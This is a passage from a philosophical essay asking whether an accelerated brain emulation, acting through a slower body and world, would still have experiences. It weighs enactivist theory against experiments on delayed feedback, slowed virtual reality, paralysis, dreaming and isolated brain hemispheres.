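With gd at 0.3, the error takes about one clock second to fall to a hundredth of its original size. That is six internal seconds at k = 6, and about 16 internal minutes at k = 1,000. At the higher speed, the emulation waits 100 internal seconds to see any result of its first nudge, so it must be extremely patient to follow the cup as well as a person can.

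The emulation's corrections also can't be too weak, or the body will fall. *Anticipatory coadaptation of ankle stiffness and sensorimotor gain for standing balance* calculates that, for a given delay, only a limited range of gains keeps a standing body upright. An emulation balancing a robot therefore has to reduce its corrections to about the human rate in clock time and keep them there, even though each wobble now seems to it to last for many minutes.

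A faithful emulation inherits gains that suit its original's body, and raising k doesn't reset them, so something else has to adjust them. The fish in the experiment by Demarchi and colleagues could partly do this themselves. When the experimenters changed how strongly swimming moved the pattern, the fish's responsiveness changed to compensate, and the product of gain and delay stayed almost the same. The researchers traced this to the way the fish respond to visual motion on a roughly logarithmic scale and change speed in proportion to their current speed. But with about half a second of extra delay, the wavering became highly regular, which suggests that the fish had crossed the threshold of instability. The same mechanism limits how large the swings can get, so an accelerated fish would probably weave steadily instead of losing control.

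People also adjust to delays, partly by prediction. *Learning an Intermittent Control Strategy for Postural Balancing* notes that prediction works when a target moves regularly, and Parker, Weightman and colleagues (2020), in *Sensorimotor delays in tracking may be compensated by negative feedback control*, suggest that the visual system may simply extrapolate a target's position from its motion. An accelerated mind would have plenty of internal time to make such predictions. It could control the camera competently by working out one good correction, sending it, and then waiting, though this would be more like playing chess by post than following something with one's eyes.

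### Laws of geometry and laws of timing

Some sensorimotor laws don't involve time. The outline of a still pitcher, for instance, changes with the viewer's position in the same way however fast the viewer moves. An accelerated mind can still rely on these laws of geometry.

Pouring tea, catching a ball and holding a conversation all depend on laws of timing, which govern how fast things happen or how long they take. If a mind runs k times faster, we can rewrite these laws in its internal time T by replacing t with T/k. Laws of geometry stay the same because they don't contain t. But the distance a dropped cup has fallen, ½at², where a is the acceleration due to gravity, becomes ½(a/k²)T². At k = 1,000, a mind that went by its internal clock would judge gravity to be a million times weaker than normal.

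This doesn't exactly match the split between open and closed loops. Squeezing a sponge is a closed loop, but what it reveals depends mostly on distance and force. The way the delay between the two ears changes as the head turns belongs to the sensorimotor environment, yet it is a law about timing.

*Sensorimotor Contingencies* (Pak, 2025) uses a simpler division between constraints, the immediate physical results of a movement, and habits, which unfold over time as a perceiver acts and responds. Catching a fly ball is a habit. The catcher runs so that the ball seems to rise at a constant speed and grow at a constant rate, and if both stay constant, the ball arrives at the catcher's hand. The catcher corrects any drift by using the constraint that moving left shifts the ball's image to the right.

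The rule would still lead the emulation to the ball if the ball seemed a thousand times slower, because a constant speed would still be constant. But a ball in the air for four clock seconds would hang there for 67 internal minutes. A human visual system might not register motion that slow, and the emulation would have to compare the ball's current position with its position some minutes earlier. It could still catch the ball, but it would be using a different skill from the one learned by the person it was copied from.

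Pak also points out a gap in the mathematics. The simplest formal version of the theory represents the current input as a list of numbers, and each action turns it into a new list. Only the perceiver's actions can change the input, and Pak describes adding a world that changes by itself as an open problem. A mind in that simplified world would lose no contingencies by speeding up, because nothing would happen between its actions for it to miss or wait for. Real cups and people change while the mind is doing nothing, so the question about accelerated minds arises mainly in the least developed part of the theory.

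*Learning to perceive in the sensorimotor approach* (Di Paolo, Barandiaran and colleagues, 2014) uses a mathematical account of learning that helps show how a timed skill breaks down. It analyses bouncing a ball as a cycle in which the person pushes the ball down, hears it land, waits for it to return, prepares the muscles, absorbs the impact and pushes again. The cycle works if two conditions hold. The first is stability, which means that at each stage the person's actions and the ball's movements keep each other within the usual range. The second is transition, which means that each stage leads to the next. If the person switches to a much heavier ball, the familiar push no longer works and stability is lost. On a sloping floor the push may go well, but the transition fails because the ball doesn't come back to the same place.

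An accelerated mind could fail in both ways. At k = 6, the tracker breaks the stability condition, because each correction makes the next error worse. An emulated ball-bouncer with an ordinary body could break the transition condition by waiting the usual time by its own clock. Suppose the original person had learned to tense the hand half a second after the ball hit the floor. At k = 1,000, the emulation would send that command half a millisecond after the impact, when the ball had hardly begun to rise.

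Di Paolo and colleagues say that a broken cycle will not reliably recover unless the perceiver or the environment starts working differently. The emulation could learn a new rhythm, or a programmer could speed up the ball. For an enactivist these are quite different remedies, because the new rhythm restores success at the task, while the faster ball restores the emulation's old way of interacting with it.

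Learning sometimes gives the accelerated mind an advantage. When it pours tea at k = 1,000, it has more than 16 internal minutes in every clock second to notice that the cup is nearly full. Its old habit of tilting the pot back after a moment would fail, but by watching the level it might pour more accurately than any human. Conversation leaves less room for this, because the timing of a hesitation or an interruption carries meaning. An emulation could measure a half-second pause precisely, but the pause would last eight internal minutes, and the emulation would probably have to infer the hesitation that the human it was copied from would simply have heard.

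### Gibson's middle range

James Gibson, the psychologist who founded the ecological approach to perception, thought that an animal's environment is partly defined by timescale. *Scale Matters* (Gastelum, 2020) reports his view that the physical world exists at every scale, from nanoseconds to millennia, but an animal's environment exists only at the middle scale on which the animal behaves. For humans, this runs from hundreds of milliseconds to years. Gibson also held that animals perceive events and not time itself, which he regarded as an abstraction.

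Gibson's range may reflect what a mind can follow, in which case its limits in clock time should shrink by a factor of k. At k = 1,000, it would run from a few tenths of a millisecond to some hours or days. A falling cup and a conversation would both be within it, but the changing seasons would be too slow. The mind could also follow some events lasting less than a millisecond, but an ordinary body can't do anything that quickly.

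The range might instead depend on what the body can do, which fits better with Gibson's emphasis on behaviour. Raising k would then not change the range in clock time. For a mind sped up a thousandfold, a lower limit of 300 milliseconds would last five internal minutes. On shorter timescales, where nearly all its moment-to-moment thinking would happen, the mind would have physical surroundings but no environment in Gibson's sense. Gibson had no reason to choose between these readings, since an ordinary human's mind and body work at similar speeds. Gastelum describes both enactivists and ecological psychologists as treating cognition as inherently extended in time. Even the stronger claim that real timing is essential to all cognition would leave open whether the relevant timing is the mind's or the body's.

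## What do experiments with delayed and slowed feedback show?

Nobody has accelerated a human mind, so the nearest experiments delay or slow part of a person's world instead. A person in a virtual world that runs at two-fifths of normal speed faces the same mismatch as an emulation would at k = 2.5, running 2.5 times faster than its world. A delay between moving a hand and seeing it move is a narrower version of the same problem, because any fixed delay in a body would last k times longer for an accelerated mind.

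### Acting through a delay

People who wear prisms that shift everything they see to one side soon learn to reach accurately again. In 1966, Held, Efstathiou and Greene found that this learning stopped if people saw their hand 300 milliseconds late. Held and Durlach describe a follow-up that included shorter delays in *Telepresence, Time Delay, and Adaptation*. Twelve male students looked into a mirror at a spot of light that followed their hidden right hand. The experimenters shifted the spot 1.5 inches sideways, delayed it by up to 570 milliseconds, and had each student sweep his hand back and forth for two minutes. They then switched off the spot and measured how far the student's reaching had shifted to compensate.

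Delays of 30 and 60 milliseconds made no detectable difference. At 120 milliseconds the students adapted less, but even at the longest delays they adapted 30 to 40% as much as with no delay. This effect was milder than the one from 1966, and Held and Durlach say they do not understand why the learning levelled off. With a short delay, the hand seemed to be dragging through a thick liquid. Beyond a couple of hundred milliseconds, what the students saw seemed less and less connected to their real hand.

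Those students were adapting to a sideways shift, and the delay made this harder. In the early 1960s, several researchers had tested whether people can adapt to a delay itself, and concluded that they can't. Cunningham, Billock and Tsou (2001), in *Sensorimotor Adaptation to Violations of Temporal Contiguity*, disagreed, suspecting that people in the earlier studies had slowed down, which makes a delay almost harmless. If a hand moves at one centimetre per second, an image of it that is 200 milliseconds old is only two millimetres out of place.

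The experimenters therefore designed a game that players could not slow down. A small square fell down the screen at a fixed speed, and the player steered it between obstacles with a mouse. Ten people practised with the square responding 235 milliseconds late, while ten others watched a video. The players got better within about three minutes. When the experimenters removed the added delay, leaving only the computer's own 35 milliseconds, the players crashed more often than they had before practising, as if they were still allowing for the delay.

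This result may not be reliable. In a doctoral thesis, *Doing and Time*, Kennedy (2009) repeated the experiment with 20 new people. After practising with the delay, players' success rates fell by about 8% of their original level, compared with 1% in the group that watched a video, but the difference was not statistically significant. Kennedy then tried a task that could better detect small changes in timing. Participants turned their heads to move a laser spot between two lights that flashed alternately, while the spot lagged 250 milliseconds behind. This time they learned to move earlier, and they kept doing so after the delay was removed. But Kennedy detected no change in how they perceived the timing of their movements and the spot.

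An accelerated mind might therefore learn to control a slow body well by sending commands early, even if the body always seemed slow to respond. Success at a task would then be poor evidence that acting felt the way it did before the mind sped up.

### Which came first?

Felt timing does shift in simpler tasks. In *Motor-Sensory Recalibration Leads to an Illusory Reversal of Action and Sensation*, Stetson, Cui and colleagues (2006) asked 25 people to press a key and say whether a flash came before or after the press. Most flashes came 35 milliseconds after the press in one block of trials and 135 milliseconds after it in another. The remaining flashes came at unpredictable times, some before the press.

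Once people had got used to the longer delay, the flash had to come 44 milliseconds later than before, on average, to seem simultaneous with the press. The shift was in this direction for 24 of the 25 people. A flash that closely followed the press now often seemed to come before it. Heron and colleagues (2009) produced the same reversal with sounds in *Effect before Cause*. After adapting to a click that followed each mouse press by 200 milliseconds, people tended to report that a click only 25 milliseconds after the press had come first.

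The adjustment is quick and temporary. Stetson and colleagues estimated that it reached full size within about 20 trials. In *Motor-Sensory Recalibration Modulates Perceived Simultaneity of Cross-Modal Events at Different Distances*, ten people then switched to a task that required no action from them, and the effect faded after about 35 trials.

The adjustment is also incomplete, since 44 milliseconds is less than half of the added delay. In brain scans, a region at the front of the brain was most active when people experienced the reversal. Stetson and colleagues infer that the brain keeps its old record of timing alongside the adjusted one, which could explain why the adjustment is incomplete. If the brain does keep both, an emulation that had got used to a slow body might still notice that the timing was wrong.

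Longer delays produced less adjustment. With 250, 500 and 1,000 milliseconds of added delay, the average shifts were 30, 13 and −4 milliseconds, none of them reliably different from zero. Stetson and colleagues think the brain expects an action's results to follow at once, and adjusts its timing only for events it still treats as results. Studies of causal judgement fit this explanation. When pressing a key made a triangle light up on a screen, people stopped noticing the connection if the delay exceeded two seconds. In later studies, a delay impaired people's judgements less if they had reason to expect it.

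An accelerated mind would know that its body was slow, so it could judge correctly that it had moved the cup, much as someone who posts a letter knows why a reply arrives a week later. But knowing that you caused something is different from feeling yourself do it, and the adjustment that Stetson and colleagues measured had disappeared once the delay reached one second.

### Whose hand is it?

If an experimenter strokes a rubber hand and a person's hidden real hand at the same time, the rubber hand can start to feel like the person's own. In *Rubber Hand Illusion under Delayed Visual Feedback*, Shimada, Fukuda and Hiraki (2009) varied the delay between the touch people felt and the touch they saw. The illusion was significantly stronger with delays under 300 milliseconds than with longer ones.

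Moving a hand is closer to the accelerated mind's situation than having it stroked. Ismail and Shimada (2016), in *'Robot' Hand Illusion under Delayed Visual Feedback*, gave people a glove that controlled a virtual hand, with delays between 90 and 590 milliseconds. People's sense of ownership (that the hand was part of their body) and of agency (that they controlled it) were both stronger with delays under 190 milliseconds than with longer ones. Shibuya, Unenaka and Ohki (2021), in *Predictability of Delayed Visual Feedback Under Rubber Hand Illusion Modulates Localization*, tested delays from 80 to 680 milliseconds and found that people could feel their hand to be nearer the fake one without feeling that the fake one was theirs.

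In all these experiments, people could feel their real hand moving on time inside the glove, which conflicted with the late movement of the virtual hand. An emulation with a slow robot arm would have no such conflict, because it has no other arm and its touch sensors and camera both track the same slow limb. It might therefore find the arm sluggish but still feel that the arm was its own.

A different mismatch could still arise between the emulation's senses. If the camera's signal arrived 20 clock milliseconds after the signal from the touch sensors, a human-speed mind would hardly notice. At k = 15, the gap would last 300 internal milliseconds, a delay at which Shimada and colleagues found that the rubber hand illusion weakened. At k = 1,000, the emulation would feel a touch and see it 20 internal seconds later. An engineer could fix this by delaying the touch signal to match, but touch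 would then be as late as sight.

A body can also move slowly without responding late. Hapuarachchi, Inoue and colleagues (2026), in *Movement speed of an autonomous prosthetic limb shapes embodiment*, showed 19 male students a virtual body with a robotic left forearm, while a brace kept each student's real elbow straight. When a student brought the upper arm close enough to a target, the robotic forearm bent towards it by itself. This movement took 125, 250 or 500 milliseconds, or 1, 2 or 4 seconds, and the students rated the arm after each block of 15 reaches.

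Ownership and agency were highest when the movement took one second, and significantly lower at 125 milliseconds and at 4 seconds. Hapuarachchi and colleagues point out that people in an earlier study took about a second when they could reach at their own pace. Only the fastest movement made the students markedly uncomfortable. When the forearm was slow, they also moved their own upper arms more slowly, without being told to.

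At k = 4, an ordinary one-second reach takes four internal seconds, as long as the slowest movement in this study. The comparison is loose because the students didn't control the forearm's path, whereas an emulation would control the whole arm. But the study suggests that a familiar pace contributes to the sense of having a body, even when the arm starts moving on time. The students tended to slow down to match the arm, and doing the same might help an emulation, at least at modest speeds.

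### A world at two-fifths speed

Rietzler, Geiselhart and Rukzio (2017), in *The Matrix Has You*, came closest to showing people the world as an accelerated mind would experience it. Sixteen people in a virtual-reality headset hit bubbles that flew towards them through falling rain. In the slow-motion conditions, the bubbles, rain and sounds all ran at 0.4 times normal speed. Sometimes the player's virtual body still moved normally, which resembles having a fast mind and a fast body in an ordinary world. At other times, the experimenters slowed the body too by limiting how quickly its joints could turn, which resembles having a fast mind in an ordinary body.

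The slow body followed the player without a pause, but it fell behind if the player moved faster than the limit, and players soon stopped moving that fast. With a limit of about 60 degrees per second for the upper body, their right elbows turned at 57 to 62 degrees per second on average, compared with 127 at normal speed. They usually adjusted within about half a second of a change. When only the world was slow, they kept moving at their usual speed.

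Each game lasted 70 seconds, and players then estimated its length. At normal speed, the typical estimate was 1.09 times the true length, or about 76 seconds. Slowing only the world left the estimate almost unchanged, at 1.07. With the simplest version of the slow body, the estimate fell to 0.84, or about 59 seconds. Across the slow-body versions, Rietzler and colleagues reported a reduction of around 25%.

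This is at most weak evidence against the view that internal time is experienced time. The pace of the body did affect how long the game seemed, but if felt time had simply followed the pace of the world and body, the estimates should have fallen by 60%. They also varied enormously between players. The players with slow bodies had been moving at about half their usual speed, so they may have had fewer actions by which to judge the time. And underestimating the length of a game, like underestimating the length of a film, does not mean having experienced less of it.

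Players felt about as present in the virtual world when it was slow as when it ran normally. They reported a loss of control only in the version where moving too fast slowed the virtual body even more. Rietzler and colleagues did not ask whether the body felt like the player's own. Still, people could get used to a mismatch of 2.5, and most said they liked it.

### Steering the camera

Paul Bach-y-Rita pioneered the camera-and-vibrator system for blind people that Noë compares with vision. It is an example of sensory substitution, which uses technology to let one sense do some of the work of another. These users seemed to need to steer the camera themselves to perceive objects out in space. If perception does depend on such control, an accelerated mind might struggle to perceive objects this way, because its camera would turn slowly relative to its thinking.

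The experiments on delay support a weaker claim about control, that active control clearly helps people adjust but some adjustment happens without it. Stetson and colleagues ran a version in which the key rose and tapped the person's finger. The felt order of tap and flash shifted by only 16 milliseconds, compared with 44 when people pressed the key themselves. When Held and Durlach moved the students' relaxed arms for them, the students still adapted, but less than when they moved their arms themselves.

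A sceptic can also argue that users of these devices might have learned to interpret patterns on the skin, as a reader interprets print, without coming to perceive objects in anything like the way sighted people do. This would favour an accelerated mind, since people can still read with long pauses between words. But if users perceive objects directly because the pattern changes as the camera turns, slowing the turn might greatly affect what they perceive.

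Some philosophers have argued from sensory substitution that the physical machinery of consciousness sometimes extends beyond the body. Wheeler (2015), in *Extended Consciousness*, concludes that this argument is not decisive. Users might need to steer a camera only to train the brain, which then produces the experience by itself. In that case, an emulation copied from a trained user could produce the experience without steering a camera.

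### From milliseconds to minutes

To compare these results with an accelerated mind, suppose an emulation running at human speed has got used to a robot body with a delay of 0.1 seconds between a command and its visible result. If it then runs at speed factor k, the same delay lasts 0.1k internal seconds, which is 0.1(k − 1) seconds more than it is used to. The table gives the speed factor at which this extra delay would equal the delays in three of the experiments. This conversion is rough, and none of the experimenters makes it.

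| Experiment | Result | Added delay | Equivalent speed factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held and Durlach | People adapt less to a sideways shift | 120 milliseconds | 2.2 |
| Ismail and Shimada | Ownership and agency weaken | Over 190 milliseconds | About 3 |
| Stetson and colleagues | The felt order of press and flash no longer shifts | 1 second | 11 |

Noticeable changes could therefore begin at k = 2 or 3, far below the speeds that most writers on emulation have in mind. At k = 1,000, the extra delay is about 100 seconds, a hundred times the longest delay in the table. These experiments don't show whether a sense of agency that is weak at half a second would be even weaker at 100 seconds, or would have been replaced by something else. Operators of remote-controlled machines often deal with long delays by making one move and waiting for the result, and an accelerated tracker could do the same.

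The conversion may also exaggerate the problem, because speeding up a mind does more than lengthen the delay. In the experiments, people's hands moved at a normal pace, so a longer delay put the image further behind. For an accelerated mind, the hand slows down in internal time by the same factor as the delay grows. If the hand moves at v centimetres per clock second and the image is d clock seconds late, the image is vd centimetres out of place. For a mind running k times faster, the hand's speed in internal time is v/k and the delay is kd, so the image is still vd centimetres out of place. An accelerated mind that had learned to expect a slow hand would see it no further from its true position than before. One that still expected the hand to arrive within an internal second would be wrong about almost every movement it made.

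All the people in these experiments kept having experiences, which they reported in questionnaires. But nearly all of their interaction with the world continued normally. While one hand lagged or the bubbles drifted, they still breathed, kept their balance and felt the floor at the usual human pace. An enactivist could say that this is why they kept having experiences. To test that reply, we need cases such as dreaming and sensory isolation, in which a person loses much more of that interaction at once.

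## Can there be experience while the loop is cut?

People often have experiences while much of their exchange with the world has stopped. Dreamers lie still with their eyes closed, and some paralysed patients cannot move at all but are aware of what is happening around them. An accelerated mind is less cut off than these people because its surroundings still respond to it, though very slowly. If experience can survive without the loop between movement and sensation, slowing the loop is not enough to end it.

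Many of the waits an accelerated mind would face are also shorter than an ordinary dream. A person might dream for 15 minutes at a stretch. At k = 1,000, a half-second squeeze of a sponge takes about eight internal minutes.

### Unable to move

Damage to part of the brainstem can leave a person unable to move except to blink and look up and down. People with this condition, called locked-in syndrome, can still hold a conversation by blinking. In *Are There Islands of Awareness?*, Bayne, Seth and Massimini (2020) describe patients who lose even those movements. They see every reason to think that these patients remain conscious.

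Surgical patients sometimes end up in a similar state by accident. Anaesthetists often give a drug that paralyses the muscles alongside the drugs that cause unconsciousness, and the paralysis can outlast the unconsciousness. Pandit (2025), in *Movements During Intended General Anesthesia and Psychologically Traumatic Accidental Awareness*, reports a large British audit in which about 1 in 8,000 patients who received a paralysing drug were aware during their operation, compared with 1 in 136,000 of those who did not. The rates probably differ because a patient who can move will stir, and the staff can then give more anaesthetic. *An experimental study of the effect of neuromuscular blockade on EEG-based measures* gives a much higher estimate of about 1 in 900 for awareness that patients later recall, and warns that a paralysed patient may look unconscious.

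A person can therefore have experiences without moving. This is consistent with O'Regan and Noë's account, which counts shifts of attention, as well as movements of the eyes and body, as ways of exploring a scene. A paralysed patient can still listen to one voice and then another. An accelerated mind could also shift its attention without moving, as quickly as ever in internal time. Its camera might need 50 internal seconds to swing from a cup to a face, but if both were already in view, its attention could move between them in a fraction of an internal second.

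The experience might still be bad. Pandit reports that patients found being unable to move more distressing than pain, because they at least recognised pain. Some felt entombed. Only those who had received a paralysing drug suffered psychological trauma afterwards. To an emulation running at k = 1,000, its human-speed robot arm might likewise seem unresponsive at first. Unlike the patients, though, the emulation could know what to expect.

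### Losing the senses too

Most paralysed patients can still hear and feel. Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves, can come closer to cutting the whole loop. Bayne and colleagues describe extreme cases in which patients are completely paralysed and lose much of their sensation. Doctors can mistake the condition for brain death, although the brain's electrical activity looks like that of an awake brain or is only slightly slowed. Many of these patients report vivid dreams and hallucinations, some resembling those of people in sensory deprivation tanks. Those who recover tend to be confused and remember little, but some recall being vividly conscious while completely paralysed.

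The anaesthetic ketamine has a similar but shorter effect. At some doses it blocks signals from both inside and outside the body, and patients may have vivid and sometimes terrifying experiences during surgery.

These reports can only come from people who regained contact with the world and remembered what had happened. They show that experience can continue through a severe interruption, but not how often it does or how long it could last.

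### A still image fades

Vision depends on change more than it seems to. Even when people stare at something, their eyes keep making tiny movements. Experimenters can cancel these out with an optical device that moves the image along with the eye, which keeps it on the same part of the retina. The image then loses contrast, breaks into fragments or fades to grey. O'Regan and Noë think this fits their view that seeing is a way of probing the world, but they accept that it happens partly because cells early in the visual system respond weakly to anything that stays the same.

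Whichever explanation is right, fading could be a problem for an accelerated mind. Suppose an emulation looks through a camera that makes one or two small movements a second, as a human eye does. At k = 1,000, those movements would come 8 to 17 internal minutes apart. If the emulated visual system adapts as its original did, a cup hanging in mid-air would fade from view long before the camera moved again. A person watching a glacier doesn't have this problem, because their eyes are never completely still. An engineer could presumably prevent the fading by shifting the image slightly, thousands of times per clock second, before it reaches the emulated brain.

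The emulation might also struggle to learn new objects. O'Regan and Noë describe an experiment in which three unfamiliar symbols, resembling Chinese characters, vanished whenever viewers moved their eyes. People needed hundreds of trials to learn to tell them apart, and often failed again when a symbol appeared just half a degree from its usual place. Yet people can pick out a target picture from a series that shows a new one every eighth of a second, which leaves no time for eye movements. O'Regan and Noë suspect that viewers do this by spotting a few distinctive features of familiar things. An accelerated mind might therefore recognise familiar objects, such as a cup or a face, easily but take a very long time, by its own clock, to learn an unfamiliar one.

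### Isolated hemispheres

Bayne and colleagues call a stream of experience an "island of awareness" if no sensory input shapes it and no behaviour can express it. One possible example is the disconnected hemisphere after hemispherotomy, an operation for severe epilepsy. Surgeons leave the damaged hemisphere in the skull with its blood supply, but cut its connections to the rest of the brain. The other hemisphere supports the patient's ordinary waking life, so asking the patient can't establish whether the disconnected one is conscious.

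In *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex*, Colombo, Favaro and colleagues (2025) compared electrical recordings from ten children before and after such surgery. Surgeons disconnected a whole hemisphere in seven of the children and a large part of one in the other three. The children were awake for every recording, including the last, nearly three years after the operation. The disconnected cortex produced large, slow waves, fewer than two per second, and by the main measure its activity matched deep sleep. Activity on the opposite side resembled that of an awake brain.

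Colombo and colleagues provisionally conclude that awareness in the isolated cortex is absent or reduced. Blauwblomme, Demertzi and colleagues (2020), in *Complete hemispherotomy leads to lateralized functional organization and lower level of consciousness*, had reached a similar view from brain scans of two children. A later scanning study found a network active in daydreaming intact, and its researchers raised the possibility of an island of awareness. Slow waves do not settle the matter either, because people sometimes report an experience after waking from the deepest stage of sleep. In one large survey, they reported none about 70% of the time.

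Colombo and colleagues think the isolated hemisphere slowed mainly because the surgery cut it off from the brainstem and thalamus, deep structures that help keep the cortex awake. Their reason is that the healthy hemisphere lost its links to its partner too and did not slow down. An accurate emulation would include the brainstem and thalamus, running as fast as everything else. So although cortex without a world seems to fall into a permanent sleep, which appears to support the enactivists, we can learn little from these recordings about what a slow world would do to an emulation.

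### What enactivists say about dreams

Dreaming is harder for enactivists to explain, because the dreamer's brain is whole and healthy. It blocks most signals from the senses and most commands to the muscles, yet it seems to the dreamer that they are in a world. Revonsuo (2001), responding to O'Regan and Noë, called dreaming "a serious unaccountable anomaly" for their approach. Enactivists have three main replies, and each defends a different part of their position.

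Radical enactivists answer that dreams are derivative experience, which draws almost entirely on past interaction. Myin and Degenaar add that all perception draws on the past to some extent, so dreams differ from it only in degree. This reply fits the claims that experience needs a history and that it needs practical know-how, since a dreamer has both. But it is incompatible with the claim that every experience needs ongoing interaction. An accelerated mind would lie somewhere between a dreamer and an ordinary perceiver, and its experience would be no more mysterious than theirs.

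O'Regan and Noë suggest instead that dreams are poorer than waking perception. In their example, the writing on a card in a dream is different every time the dreamer looks at it. They think the visual system cannot keep a scene stable without access to the real world. This is consistent with stable perception requiring ongoing interaction, but it doesn't show that all experience does, because unstable dreams are still experiences.

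Rosen (2018), in *Enactive or inactive?*, also disputes Noë's factual claim that dreams are not "full-blown" perceptual consciousness, arguing that some dreams replicate waking experience, even in periods of sleep when the dreamer is shut off from the surroundings. Research on lucid dreamers, who know that they are dreaming, partly supports each side. Some have performed a planned gymnastic routine in a dream, including jumps and a forward roll, which requires a fairly orderly dream world. But in a survey, lucid dreamers remembered what they had planned to do only about half the time, and when they did remember, they failed more than half the time, usually because they woke up or something in the dream got in the way.

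The remaining reply is that a dreamer still has a living body. Cosmelli and Thompson (2010) hold that experience depends on the brain and body working as an integrated system, and a sleeping body still breathes, pumps blood and releases hormones. Dreams therefore can't refute the claim that experience requires life. *Minimal selves, dreaming minds, and sleeping bodies* describes dreamers who felt present in a scene without a body, or as a point with no size, but these reports can't refute the claim either, because the dreamers had real bodies in bed.

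This reply doesn't defend the claim about ongoing interaction with the surroundings, since a heartbeat is not an interaction with a cup or a sponge. It also has little to do with speed, because if a simulated body is enough, its heartbeat and hormones can run at the same speed as the emulated brain, even when the outside world does not.

### Clark's whole cat

In *Dreaming the Whole Cat* (2012), Clark argues that what the brain does in dreams also explains much of waking perception. The title refers to Noë's example of a cat behind a picket fence. We see only strips of the cat but have a sense of the whole animal. Noë explains this, like our sense of the far side of a tomato, by our ability to move and bring the rest into view. On Clark's account, the brain uses an internal model of the world to predict sensory input, and corrects the model when the predictions fail. The model already includes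 whole cats. A brain that can predict a scene this way can also produce one from within, as in dreams, so the world need not be part of what makes up the experience.

Clark's view is close to the enactivist claim about know-how, since a model that predicts how a cat's appearance will change with movement plays much the same role as a practical grasp of those changes. They disagree about whether experience requires using this know-how in a live exchange with the world. Clark can also explain why dreams are unstable, since a sleeping brain gets little sensory input to correct its predictions.

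Barandiaran (2012), in *Pushing the accelerator on enactive perception*, concedes that enactivists may have to revise their most radical claims about the outside world, and suggests that brain circuits linking sensation with the preparation of movement underlie know-how about movements a person isn't making. But Barandiaran uses a simulation to argue that live interaction with the environment has effects that sensory input alone cannot have. A simple agent steered towards a light while the simulation recorded its sensory input. An identical agent that could not move then received the recording, and its internal activity differed qualitatively from the first agent's.

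This shows that the same input can affect a system that can act on it differently from one that can't, but not that only the moving agent could have had that internal activity. Two identical systems that start in the same state and receive the same input will behave identically, unless chance plays a role. The two agents presumably differed in some small way that only the moving one could correct. An emulation that started in the right state could go through the same internal steps with a recording as with a real world, and Clark would expect it to have the same experience.

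In *Experiential Fantasies, Prediction, and Enactive Minds*, Kirchhoff accepts that the brain anticipates but argues that its predictions belong to a larger system of brain, body and environment. Kirchhoff claims only that some conscious experiences involve the world in this way, which is compatible with dreams and with an accelerated mind that loses some kinds of experience and keeps others.

### How fast does time pass in a dream?

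If experience can continue without the world, it might also speed up. The 19th-century French scholar Alfred Maury thought it did. He had a long dream about the French Revolution that ended at the guillotine, and woke to find that a piece of the bed had fallen on his neck. He concluded that the whole dream had formed at the moment of waking.

Later studies mostly found otherwise. Dement and Kleitman woke sleepers 5 or 15 minutes into REM sleep, the stage most closely associated with vivid dreams, and asked them which it was. The sleepers were right 92 times out of 111. Another researcher found that complex or very emotional dreams could seem to last many times longer than they had, but that finding depends on how people judge time after waking.

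Lucid dreamers can mark time during the dream itself, by moving their eyes left and right in an agreed pattern that electrodes pick up. In a pilot study by Stephen LaBerge, counting from one to ten took about as long in a lucid dream as it did awake. Erlacher, Schädlich and colleagues (2014), in *Time for actions in lucid dreams*, asked people to count, walk or do a short gymnastic routine, first awake and then in a lucid dream:

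| Task | Dreamers | Time awake | Time in a lucid dream | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting to 10, 20 and 30 | 5 | 50.3 seconds | 64.0 seconds | 27% longer, not statistically significant |
| Walking 10, 20 and 30 steps | 7 | 37.7 seconds | 57.5 seconds | 53% longer |
| Gymnastic routine | 8 | 6.6 seconds | 8.1 seconds | 23% longer |

The groups were small, and 16 of the 37 recorded dreams did not meet the researchers' criteria. In one of those 16, the dreamer felt slower than usual and said that the forward roll "lasted almost eternally". The routine did take longer, at 14.8 seconds instead of 5.6.

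Dreamed actions therefore take roughly as long as real ones, or somewhat longer, even though no real floor or falling object sets their pace. This suggests the timing comes from the brain, the body or both. If it comes from the brain alone, a dreaming emulation at k = 1,000 would count to ten in about 11 milliseconds of clock time. Believers in accelerated experience would say it felt like the usual 11 seconds. But the body may also contribute. Erlacher and colleagues suggest that dreamed movements take longer because the muscles send no feedback, or because the brain processes information more slowly in REM sleep.

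Some brain activity runs faster than the events it repeats. When a rat runs along a track, cells in its hippocampus, a structure involved in memory and navigation, fire in a sequence that follows the route. The sequence often recurs later, which neuroscientists call replay. During quiet rest and non-REM sleep, replay is usually much faster than the original run, often by a factor of ten or more. Louie and Wilson found that replay during REM sleep was about 1.4 times slower than the original run.

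In fast replay, a rat's brain runs through a journey in a fraction of the time the journey took. But nobody has shown that the rat experiences the replay, let alone experiences it as a complete journey. Each burst of replay is very short and involves only part of the brain's activity, whereas an accelerated mind would run every process faster.

### Alone with a nearly still world

Most of the evidence from dreams and paralysis suggests that an accelerated mind would still have experiences when the world had almost stopped responding to it. This assumes that an emulation could have experiences at human speed, which enactivists who think experience requires a living body may deny. An emulation at k = 1,000 might remember, imagine and think while it waited, with a faint or motionless scene in the background.

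The emulation would even have an advantage over a dreamer, because the writing on a real card stays the same. It could check the card as often as it liked and keep its internal model accurate, as long as the image didn't fade. Anything outside the camera's view would take much longer to check.

Much less is known about long waits. At k = 1,000, one clock hour is about six weeks of internal time, during which the emulation would receive only an hour's worth of physical events. It might be more like a patient in sensory isolation than a dreamer who will soon wake up. In severe Guillain-Barré syndrome, the sleep-wake cycle breaks down as the condition persists, though the illness itself may be partly responsible. Some of these patients hallucinate, and an emulation that lost touch with the slow events around it might begin to hallucinate in the same way.

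Barandiaran goes further and compares long-term deprivation to "mental death". In the trauma research cited there, the phrase describes survivors who feel that they have lost their former selves, so it need not mean that experience stops. Bayne and colleagues, however, write that even if a brain with no connection to the world could be conscious for a while, it might need outside input to stay conscious in the longer term. An accelerated mind would still get some input, but nobody knows how much would be enough, or whether it would have to arrive at a minimum rate by the mind's own clock.

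## Are the body and world too slow to be part of experience?

A mind might need input from the world to stay conscious without the world being part of its experience. The philosopher Ned Block thinks enactivists miss this difference. In a 2005 review of Noë's book, he argued that Noë had confused the causes of experience with what experience consists in. Noë describes a blind person who perceives a cluttered space by tapping around it with a stick. Block could agree that the tapping gives the person an experience of the space, but he thinks a certain pattern of brain activity is enough for that experience, and that the stick and the furniture matter only because they produce the pattern. *Brain in a vat or body in a world* reports Block's view that the experience would be the same if the brain state had another cause, even chance movements of particles. By the same reasoning, a slow world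 would affect an accelerated mind only through the signals that reach its brain.

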